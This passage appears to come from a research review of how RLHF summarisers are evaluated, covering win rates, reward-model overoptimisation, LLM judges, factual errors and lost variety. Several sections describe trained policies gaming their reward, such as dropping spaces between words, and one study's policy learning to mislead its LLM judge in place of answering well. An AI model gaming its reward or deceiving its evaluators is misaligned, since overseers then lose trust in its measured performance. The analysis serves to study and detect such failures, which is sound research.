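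A simple model helps to explain the rise and fall. Write the reward as true quality plus an error:

$$r=q+e.$$

PPO increases the reward $r$ without distinguishing between quality and error. If the two are independent and normally distributed with the same variance, half of any gain in reward is on average a gain in quality. Harder optimisation would then improve quality less than the reward model predicts, but would never reduce it. Quality can fall only if the errors grow much larger than the differences in quality. This can happen when the policy writes text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, because no labeler's choices have corrected the scores for such text.

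### The failure in the PPO reproduction

The open reproduction of the 2020 pipeline had the same problem in two of its runs. Huang and colleagues trained Pythia models of three sizes, each with four random seeds. A seed fixes the random choices in training, so different seeds show how much the results vary by chance. They used one learning rate throughout instead of tuning it for each model, and they trained the model on a million summaries in each PPO run.

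Larger models did better at every stage. The reward models matched human choices on 63%, 67% and 69% of the validation comparisons, from smallest to largest. The finished policies' win rates, as judged by GPT-3.5, also rose with size, reaching nearly 80% for the best 6.9B model. Both larger sizes outperformed OpenAI's released 1.3B model.

Two of the 1B runs drifted much further from their supervised models, with average log ratios of about 50 and 85. At the team's setting of $\beta=0.05$, the penalties were 2.5 and 4.25 reward points per summary, compared with 0.9 for OpenAI's 1.3B policy. Even after these penalties, the two runs ended with a higher total reward, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the references less than 20% of the time.

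Reading the summaries showed why. The policy had stopped putting spaces between words, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". That summary's content was reasonable and ended with a request for advice, but hardly anyone would want to read it. A researcher choosing between runs by reward alone would have picked these two.

GPT-3.5 caught the failure because it penalised missing spaces, which the 1B reward model tolerated. On stored pairs of summaries, the two agreed only about 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing. This low agreement can't fully explain the failure, though, because the 40% is an average over several 1B reward models and only two of the policies failed. How far each policy drifted also mattered.

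The 2.8B and 6.9B reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 much more often, 73% and 77% of the time. This is reassuring if both are usually right, but it also gives GPT-3.5 fewer chances to catch the reward model's mistakes. If GPT-3.5's disagreements with labelers were independent of the 6.9B reward model's, the two could agree at most 69% of the time on the same pairs, because that is how often the reward model matches labelers. Agreement above 69% could mean that the two models share errors, or that both are right on pairs a labeler got wrong. The published figures aren't enough to separate these explanations.

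### Which failures would a similar judge miss?

Total independence isn't the goal, since a judge that shared none of the reward model's preferences would be useless if the reward model were mostly right. The judge should share the preferences that track quality and not the errors. In the notation above, suppose the judge also sees a share $\rho$ of the reward model's error. If training changes true quality by $\Delta q$ and the exploited error by $\Delta e$, the Bradley-Terry model gives a win rate over the supervised model of

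$$\sigma(\Delta q+\rho\,\Delta e).$$

The table compares a policy that training has moderately improved with one that it has made worse, using invented numbers.

| Effect of training | Independent judge, $\rho=0$ | Judge shares half the error, $\rho=0.5$ | Reward model as judge, $\rho=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality +0.5, error +1 | 62% | 73% | 82% |
| Quality −1, error +4 | 27% | 73% | 95% |

The independent judge detects the decline. The reward model gives the worse policy the higher win rate, and the judge that shares half the error does not distinguish between the two policies. So a judge can miss a serious failure even when it shares only part of the reward model's error.

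Reward models and several LLM judges share a length bias, for example, so these judges might not catch a policy that pads its summaries. They could likewise miss an invented detail in a confident, fluent sentence, though the TL;DR experiments don't measure how often this happens. Missing spaces were an easy case because almost any outside judge would object to them.

### A reward model and GPT-4 as judges of the same policies

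*Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment*, from December 2025, used two judges: a reward model and the more independent GPT-4. The reward model was a version of DeBERTa, a smaller language model. Its training data included OpenAI's summary comparisons, which were also used to train the policies' own reward models. The two judges ranked PPO and ReMax in opposite orders on both base models, though the gaps were under a point with GPT-4 as judge.

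The paper also uses DeBERTa in XRLHF, its proposed method for correcting a trained policy's poor responses. For each policy, the researchers generated summaries of 500 posts and used DeBERTa's scores to select the unsatisfactory ones, about a quarter of the total. People helped to set the cut-off by classifying 50 samples. The method then found the training comparisons that had probably led to the bad summaries, about 2% of the reward data. It reversed their influence on the policy's reward model and trained the policy further. DeBERTa and GPT-4 both compared the resulting policy's summaries of test posts with the supervised model's.

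| Base model and algorithm | DeBERTa, before and after correction | Gain | GPT-4, before and after correction | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B, PPO | 65.8% → 76.8% | 11.0 | 70.4% → 79.2% | 8.8 |
| Pythia-2.8B, ReMax | 62.7% → 75.6% | 12.9 | 71.2% → 80.4% | 9.2 |
| Llama-2-7B, PPO | 63.6% → 75.2% | 11.6 | 68.4% → 72.5% | 4.1 |
| Llama-2-7B, ReMax | 69.6% → 77.4% | 7.8 | 67.9% → 78.1% | 10.2 |

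The average gain is 10.8 points with DeBERTa as the judge and 8.1 with GPT-4. If the correction partly moved the policies towards DeBERTa's preferences, we would expect a larger gain under DeBERTa. On this reading, about a quarter of the gain disappears under GPT-4, which had no part in choosing what to correct.

In direct comparisons on the 500 posts used for the correction, however, GPT-4 preferred the corrected policy to the uncorrected one more often than DeBERTa did, although DeBERTa had selected the summaries to fix. GPT-4 preferred the corrected policy 69% to 75% of the time and DeBERTa 62% to 73%, with GPT-4's figure higher in all four cases, by up to 10.6 points. The evidence that DeBERTa's double role inflated its verdicts is therefore mixed. GPT-4's results still support the method better, because they don't depend on the judge that helped to build it.

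After correction, the two judges still disagreed about whether PPO or ReMax was better on Pythia, but both chose ReMax on Llama. Reporting only one judge's results would have made the Pythia comparison look more conclusive than it was.

Lee and colleagues kept training and testing more separate. Their RLAIF policy learned from PaLM 2's choices, but people judged its summaries. Those people would have had no particular reason to reward a quirk of PaLM 2's. If PaLM 2 had judged the summaries, the RLAIF policy might have beaten the one trained on human labels even if the two were equally good.

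The policy trained on human labels did have human judges in both training and testing. This is less of a problem, because the test is supposed to measure human preference. But if people tend to overlook a particular kind of error, they will overlook it in both stages.

### Policies that exploit LLM judges

More recent work uses LLM judges to provide the reward itself. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied general chat models trained this way. They treated gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, as the standard of quality and trained smaller Qwen judges to imitate its scores from 0 to 9. They then trained policies using the smaller judges' scores as the reward, and used gpt-oss-120b to score the policies' responses to 1,000 new prompts.

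When the small judges gave a score without reasoning first, the 2020 pattern returned. Most policies eventually got the top score of 9 from the judge they had trained with, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges delayed the fall, but neither they nor a drift penalty prevented it.

With judges that reasoned before scoring, the policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b rose as well, but at least one policy had learned to mislead the judge instead of answering well. Liu and colleagues discovered this by reading more than 100 of its outputs. The policy, a small Llama model, also fooled GPT-4.1 on Arena-Hard, which has different prompts and a different judging format. GPT-4.1 preferred it to Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time in creative writing. Policies built on two other base models did not do nearly as well on Arena-Hard, so the trick doesn't always transfer.

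This weakens the case for relying on one outside judge. GPT-4.1 took no part in the training, but it comes from the same company as gpt-oss-120b, and both were vulnerable to the same kind of deception. Agreement on stored examples also didn't predict the problem. A 14B judge without reasoning agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more than a 4B reasoning judge did (87.8 against 85.9 out of 100), yet the policies trained with them turned out very differently.

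Mathematics is a cleaner test because its answers can be checked. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) trained a 1.5B policy with an LLM judge's verdicts as the reward, and the policy's accuracy stayed flat. With the correct answers as the reward, the same recipe raised accuracy by 5.4 points. A smaller policy showed no clear gain with either reward, so not every failure to improve was due to the judge.

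Summaries have no answer key. A 48-token limit probably gives a policy less room to manipulate its judge than a long chat answer does. The most practical extra check is to read some of the outputs. Researchers found the garbled Reddit summaries, the missing spaces and the misleading chat answers this way. Fifty TL;DR summaries fill only about three pages, but checking them for invented or missing facts takes longer because the reader also needs the original posts.

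## What a higher win rate shows about summary quality

A summary can cover the whole post but contain an invented detail, or it may be accurate but leave out the poster's main worry. A judge who chooses between two summaries combines these strengths and flaws into one verdict, and a win rate averages the verdicts. OpenAI's labelers also rated individual qualities separately, so their ratings can show what the winning summaries did better.

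### Four ratings for each summary

Stiennon and colleagues had labelers rate summaries of Reddit posts from 1 to 7 for coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. For coherence, a 4 meant that mistakes or confusing phrasing made the summary a bit hard to understand, and a 7 meant it was perfectly clear. For accuracy, a 4 meant the summary made at least one substantial claim that was missing from the post or contradicted it, and a 7 meant it had no incorrect statements or misleading implications. For coverage, a 4 meant the summary left out at least one important piece of information needed to understand the situation, and a 7 meant it included all of them. For overall quality, a 4 meant the summary was okay but could be significantly improved, and a 7 meant it was excellent.

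| Rating | Score of 4 | Score of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Omits at least one fact needed to understand the situation | Includes everything important |
| Accuracy | Makes at least one substantial claim that the post doesn't support | Has no incorrect or misleading statements |
| Coherence | Has mistakes or confusing phrasing that make it a bit hard to follow | Is perfectly clear on its own |
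| Overall quality | Represents the post acceptably but could be much better | Represents the post excellently |

A summary with any unsupported statement, however small, could score at most 5 for accuracy. Labelers could base the overall score on the other three ratings and anything else they thought important.

The preference-trained models scored higher than the supervised ones on all four ratings, with the largest gain in coverage. Longer summaries probably account for some of that gain. The 6.7B preference-trained model's summaries got the top overall score 45% of the time, about twice as often as the supervised model's or the reference summaries. Across models, overall scores rose and fell with coverage. Coherence was high for every model and had little room to improve.

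The higher win rate in 2020 did not come with lower average accuracy. But an average can change little even when serious errors become much more common. If 5% of summaries score 4 for accuracy because they contain a substantial invention and the rest score 7, the average is 6.85. If that share triples to 15%, the average falls only to 6.55. The share of summaries scoring 4 or less would show the change much more clearly.

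### A broad summary against an accurate one

Stiennon and colleagues chose one of ten disputed comparisons to illustrate how coverage and accuracy can conflict. The comparison is between two summaries of a post by a woman who dreads shopping for a wedding dress. Summary A begins "I'm having doubts about whether or not to try on wedding dresses" and adds that she doubts her bridal party can get things done. Summary B is one sentence, in which she expects to become "a blubbering baby" and upset her mother-in-law.

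| Fact in the post | In summary A | In summary B |
|---|---|---|
| She is about to try on wedding dresses | Yes | No |
| She is afraid that she will cry | No | Yes |
| Her mother left when she was 14 | No | No |
| She is afraid of offending her future mother-in-law | No | Yes |
| Her bridal party is hard to organise | Yes | No |

Each summary includes two of these five facts, but Summary A also contains the invented doubt about trying on dresses. By this count B should win, yet the labelers preferred A by four votes to three. Stiennon and colleagues explain that B fails to capture the general essence of the post. Someone who read only B might not realise there was a wedding to plan.

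Most comparisons in OpenAI's training data had only one labeler. With one labeler, the data for this pair would show only whether A or B won, not that A contained an error or that B left out half the story. A reward model trained on many such wins for A can learn to score a broad summary with a small made-up detail above a narrow, accurate one.

A win rate can rise while accuracy falls. For example, training could make a model's summaries fuller but also triple the share that contain an invented fact.

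| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries with an invented fact | 5% | 15% |
| Win rate of those summaries | 30% | 40% |
| Win rate of the other summaries | 55% | 70% |
| Overall win rate | 53.8% | 65.5% |

If the share of summaries with an invented fact had stayed at 5%, the win rate after training would have been 68.5%. The extra errors lowered it by only 3 points, because they affect 10% of the summaries and make each of those 30 points less likely to win. With 250 posts, 3 points is about one standard error. So the errors can triple without a detectable effect on the win rate, even if a judge notices every invented fact and marks it down heavily.

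### From winning more often to summarising better

To conclude from a higher win rate that a model is a better summariser, one has to assume that:

- the judge's choices track quality
- the test posts resemble the texts that people will want summarised
- the baseline is a fair standard
- the gain did not come with a loss that nobody measured

The assumption about the baseline is weakest when the baseline consists of human references written for another purpose. It matters less when researchers compare two policies directly.

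The assumption about the posts is hard to defend outside Reddit. TL;DR posts are short and mostly about relationships. On dialogues, *TofuEval* (2024) found at least one factual error in about 40 to 50% of the summaries by most models. The exception was GPT-3.5-Turbo, with errors in 24% of its summaries on one dataset. These models are old, but their error rates are far higher than those measured on TL;DR, so a good result on Reddit posts is little evidence of reliability on longer and more complicated sources.

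Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, tested how well the gains from preference training carry over to a different kind of text. They trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models on TL;DR and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with the reference summaries, both for Reddit posts and for CNN/DM news articles. The PPO policy had a higher win rate than the supervised model on both, and best-of-16 sampling had the highest. All three win rates were lower on the news articles, by similar amounts.

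The team checked GPT-4 against people on 25 texts for each model and dataset, with two people judging each summary against the reference.

| | PPO, Reddit | Supervised, Reddit | PPO, news | Supervised, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, GPT-4 | 40% | 40% | 24% | 8% |
| Win rate, people | 48% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Agreement between GPT-4 and people | 69% | 72% | 74% | 72% |

The news results fit badly with Kirk and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-4 agrees well with people, both on single comparisons and overall. PPO's win rate on news was 16 points higher than the supervised model's when GPT-4 judged the summaries, but the two were equal when people did. Each human win rate has a standard error of up to 10 points, so PPO may still be better on news. But the supervised model's win rate was 22 points lower with GPT-4 as the judge than with people, a gap that is hard to attribute to chance.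 The evidence that PPO's advantage carries over to news therefore depends largely on GPT-4's judgements, which may have underrated the supervised model.

### Invented facts in preference-trained summaries

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, measured how often summaries of TL;DR posts contain unsupported claims. They used an entailment classifier, a model that predicts whether one text supports another, to count how many summaries their posts supported. They also used Q², which uses questions and answers to test whether a summary is consistent with its post.

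They scored the summaries that OpenAI had released from its 2020 policy and those of a supervised T5 model. They also trained T5 further by reinforcement learning, using the classifier's output as the reward and penalising divergence from the supervised model.

| Summariser | Summaries the post supports | Q² score | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, supervised | 94.1% | 74.3 | 28 |
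| OpenAI's preference-trained model | 94.6% | 74.2 | 37 |
| T5, rewarded for supported summaries | 99.4% | 77.6 | 27 |

OpenAI's model beat the references about 70% of the time, but about one in 18 of its summaries contained something the post did not support, almost the same rate as for the supervised T5. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI's model, because its summaries were a third longer and had more room for mistakes. Per 1,000 tokens, it produced about 1.5 summaries with unsupported content, and the supervised T5 produced about 2.1. The two models also started from different base models, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of preference training.

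The 99.4% score is probably too favourable, since the classifier that produced it also provided the training reward. The improvement is smaller when measured with Q², which was not used in training. But human evaluators found a large improvement on XSUM, the BBC dataset, where they judged 57% of the specially trained model's summaries to be fully supported by the article, compared with 27% for the supervised model. They also found the summaries more concise and better at conveying the main point. Factual accuracy can therefore improve a great deal when training targets it, and training on preferences for the better summary does so only weakly.

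In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in summaries and found that their 6.7B reward model preferred the original about 97% of the time, so it could recognise a serious factual error when nothing else had changed. But the penalty for an error can be small. When a labeler corrected "I don't like her" to "I still like her" in one summary, the reward rose by only 0.64 points, equivalent to predicting that 65% of labelers would prefer the corrected version. A policy could easily make up for such a small penalty by adding a welcome detail elsewhere. In another summary, the correction changed what the poster had lost from a friend to a phone, and the reward fell by 0.64.

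The labels may be part of the cause. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, cite two studies which found that people labelling preferences often overlook factual errors, even when the instructions mention them. Their method uses pairs of summaries with nearly the same wording, so that the main difference is factual. They score each summary with two automatic measures of factual accuracy, and use a pair for DPO training only if both measures give the same summary the higher score. After training, the models consistently scored higher for factual accuracy.

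Ye and colleagues also found that how a model selects its words greatly affects accuracy. On TL;DR, GPT-J scored 83.6 on AlignScore, an automatic measure of factual consistency, when it always selected the most likely next token, and 60.3 with random sampling. Llama 3.2's score fell less, from 90.7 to 83.7. Some of the drop in win rate at higher temperatures may therefore come from invented facts and some from clumsier writing, and the win rate alone doesn't distinguish between them.

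### Do LLM judges notice the errors?

An invented fact counts against a summary only if the judge notices it. Fang and colleagues cite earlier findings that LLM judges may overlook factual errors. In more recent tests, researchers ask the judges about errors directly.

For *Averaging Bias* (2026), an annotator checked 492 sentences from 100 summaries against their sources, without seeing any model's verdicts. The most accurate LLM judge, Qwen3-32B, disagreed with the annotator on 10 to 14% of sentences, depending on the dataset. The weakest, Llama-3.1-8B, disagreed on up to 29%. Both are small by current standards, and the best judges available now probably do better.

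Because errors are rare in good summaries, a judge with a 10% disagreement rate can flag more error-free summaries than faulty ones. Suppose 5% of one system's summaries contain an error and the judge misclassifies 10% of both faulty and error-free summaries. It will flag 14% of the summaries, and only about a third of those will contain an error. If a second system has errors in 15% of its summaries, the judge will flag 22%. The gap between the systems shrinks from 10 points to 8, but the judge still ranks them correctly. With a 29% misclassification rate, it would flag about 31% and 35%, and the gap would be easy to miss.

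Overall disagreement can also make a judge look better than it is, because one that never reported an error would still judge 95% of the first system's summaries correctly. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) avoids this by having models describe each error they find. It then measures what share of the real errors they found and what share of the errors they described were real. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026) similarly requires judges to identify the exact sentences that contain an error.

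*Real-World Summarization* (2025), which examined short highlights of hotel descriptions and reviews, found that some LLM judges consistently report too many errors and others too few. Changing the judge could therefore change a system's apparent error rate even if its summaries stayed the same.

All these tests give the judge an easier task than a win-rate comparison does, because they prompt it to look for errors. A judge could follow Rafailov and colleagues' concise prompt without checking every claim against the post.

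### Choosing without reading the source

People's preferences may also depend less on the source text than researchers assume. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) had annotators rate summaries of 100 CNN/DM articles from 1 to 5 under different instructions. In one version, the annotators saw only the summaries and rated how much they liked them. In another, they also saw the article and rated how well each summary covered the article's important content.

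Across 12 fine-tuned summarisers, the average ratings made with and without the article had a correlation of 0.93. A rater who hasn't seen the article can't know whether a summary is accurate or complete, so the ratings made with the article probably reflected general taste as well as content. Both sets of ratings rose with summary length, so length was part of that taste.

Systems that write well may also select content well, in which case the two rankings would match even if annotators read every article carefully. A small follow-up with four annotators makes this less likely. Their ratings with the article correlated more strongly with their personal taste, as measured by their own ratings without it (0.40), than with other people's ratings of the same summaries with the article (0.19).

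### Less varied summaries

Preference training can also reduce the variety of a model's output, and a win rate cannot detect this. For a given post, let $p(y)$ be the chance that summary $y$ beats the baseline. The policy's win rate on that post is

$$W_x=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,p(y).$$

An average can't be higher than its largest term, so the best strategy for maximizing win rate is to write the summary with the highest $p(y)$ every time. If the baseline for the wedding post is always summary B, a policy that always writes A wins 57% of the time, based on the seven labelers' preferences. A policy that writes A half the time and B half the time wins only 54%, if B has an even chance against itself. Yet a service that offered both summaries would give each of the seven labelers the one they preferred.

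Kirk and colleagues measured this loss of variety on TL;DR. They took 500 test posts, sampled 16 summaries of each at temperature 1, and compared the summaries of the same post in three ways:

- the share of distinct words and phrases, corrected for length
- the difference in meaning, calculated from numerical representations of the summaries
- how often sentences from different summaries contradicted each other instead of agreeing

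The PPO policy's summaries were much less varied than the supervised model's in wording and meaning, but the two did not differ meaningfully on contradictions. PPO's summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike, which suggests that the policy was drifting towards a standard style. Best-of-16 sampling did not have this effect, so choosing summaries with a reward model isn't enough to explain the drift.

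In Kirk and colleagues' experiments, a stronger penalty for drifting from the supervised model lowered both quality and variety, though it might be expected to restore some variety. The supervised step may also affect variety. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* found that supervised and reward-based training have different effects on the variety of a model's next-token predictions and of its finished texts.

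This loss of variety is minor for most uses of a summariser. A reader usually wants one good summary, and researchers often test at temperature 0, where a model produces only one summary of each text. Kirk and colleagues say that variety matters less for summarisation than for chatbots. It matters more if a service offers several versions or uses best-of-N sampling, because choosing among 16 near-copies gains little. It may also matter when many people read summaries by the same few models. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* found that the summaries by all five of its models had a less varied vocabulary than the human ones, and that models from different companies had similar stylistic habits.

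### Measuring facts and usefulness directly

#### Checking each claim

To check a summary fact by fact, an evaluator splits it into short claims and looks for support for each one. The score is the share of claims with support. In the wedding pair, each summary makes two main claims. The post supports one of summary A's claims and both of summary B's, as things she fears, so A scores 50% and B scores 100%.

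*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* applied four automated tools of this kind, which also checked claims against outside sources. All four scored human summaries higher than the models', by an average of 0.04 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. The consistency is reassuring because the tools differ in how they divide summaries into claims and search for evidence.

Direct checks are also much better than a win rate at detecting a rise in errors. In the hypothetical example, the share of summaries with an invented fact rose from 5% to 15%. With 250 posts per system, that gap is 3.8 standard errors if the checking is perfect, and 2.3 standard errors if the checker misclassifies 10% of summaries. The same errors lowered the win rate by 3 points, which is 0.7 standard errors of the gap between two win rates.

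#### Counting key facts

The RoSE benchmark, built by Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, measures what a summary leaves out, which checking its claims doesn't reveal. The researchers broke each human reference summary into its smallest facts, and annotators marked which of these appeared in a system's summary. The basic score is the share of the reference's facts that the summary includes. Because longer summaries can include more facts, a second score penalises any summary longer than the reference.

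The task is simple enough for annotators to agree on. Their agreement was about 0.76, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.22 when they rated summaries against the article. But the task produced a very different ranking from the one based on ratings.

| CNN/DM summaries | Rating without the article | Rating with the article | Reference facts included |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.72 | 3.76 | 27% |
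| BART | 3.58 | 3.52 | 37% |
| BRIO | 3.51 | 3.49 | 43% |
| Reference summaries | 2.85 | 2.94 | not applicable |

Annotators liked GPT-3's summaries best, though these included the fewest key facts from the CNN/DM reference summaries. Length doesn't explain GPT-3's lead over BART, an older model fine-tuned on this dataset, since both models' summaries averaged 69.5 words. The low fact count doesn't prove that GPT-3's summaries left out important points, because the references often omit important points too. BART and BRIO had also learned from the references which facts the sites' editors tend to pick. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge that the references may not be the best standard. A list of key facts written from the article would allow a fairer comparison.

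LLM judges have not always been good at this kind of counting. When the team asked GPT-4 to score how much of the reference's content each CNN/DM summary included, its scores had a correlation of 0.27 with the annotators' fact counts. ROUGE-1, which only counts shared words, had a correlation of 0.47. The team used the March 2023 version of GPT-4, the same one that Rafailov and colleagues used as their judge.

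#### Asking readers to use the summary

A summary is supposed to save someone from reading the original. A third approach is therefore to give people only the summary and have them use it, for example to answer questions about the post or write the advice the poster asked for. Someone who has read the post can then mark their responses.

OpenAI's labelers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before they saw the post. Stiennon and colleagues used these notes to prepare the labelers to compare the summaries, but someone could also score the notes against the post.

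Such a test might reverse the vote on the wedding pair. A reader of summary A could reassure the woman that she doesn't have to try on dresses yet, but that isn't her problem. A reader of summary B could suggest warning her future mother-in-law that she may get emotional, which would help even if the reader didn't know a dress was involved. Neither could help with her own mother's absence. The result would also depend on the task, since someone who wanted to help organise the bridal party would learn nothing from B.

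### The case for an overall verdict

Supporters of win rates can reply that these measures leave out judgment. A fact count gives every fact the same weight, so omitting a wedding lowers the score no more than omitting a weekday. A useless summary can also get a perfect score on either measure. "Someone is worried about something" contains no invented facts, and a copy of the whole post omits nothing. OpenAI told labelers in its instructions that "there aren't hard and fast rules for trading off different dimensions", and left them to learn the balance through practice and feedback. The four labelers who chose summary A may well have been right that knowing what the post is about matters more to a reader than having every word accurate.

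This is a good argument for asking people which summary is better overall, but a weaker one for asking only that. A judge can weigh an error against better coverage only after noticing the error. A win for summary A counts the same whether the labeler saw that it overstates the woman's doubts and preferred it anyway, or missed the overstatement. The right balance between accuracy and coverage also depends on the reader. About 2% of TL;DR posts come from r/legaladvice, where a small invented detail could matter more than it would in a story about a bad date.

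Ratings of separate qualities and an overall ranking can be used together. The workers in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* rated separate qualities before they ranked the summaries, so they had considered possible errors before giving an overall verdict. The paper argues that a single overall choice tends to conflate fluent writing with useful content. A team that can't afford detailed ratings on every post could still have people check a few hundred summaries for invented and missing facts, and publish the rates of both beside the win rate.
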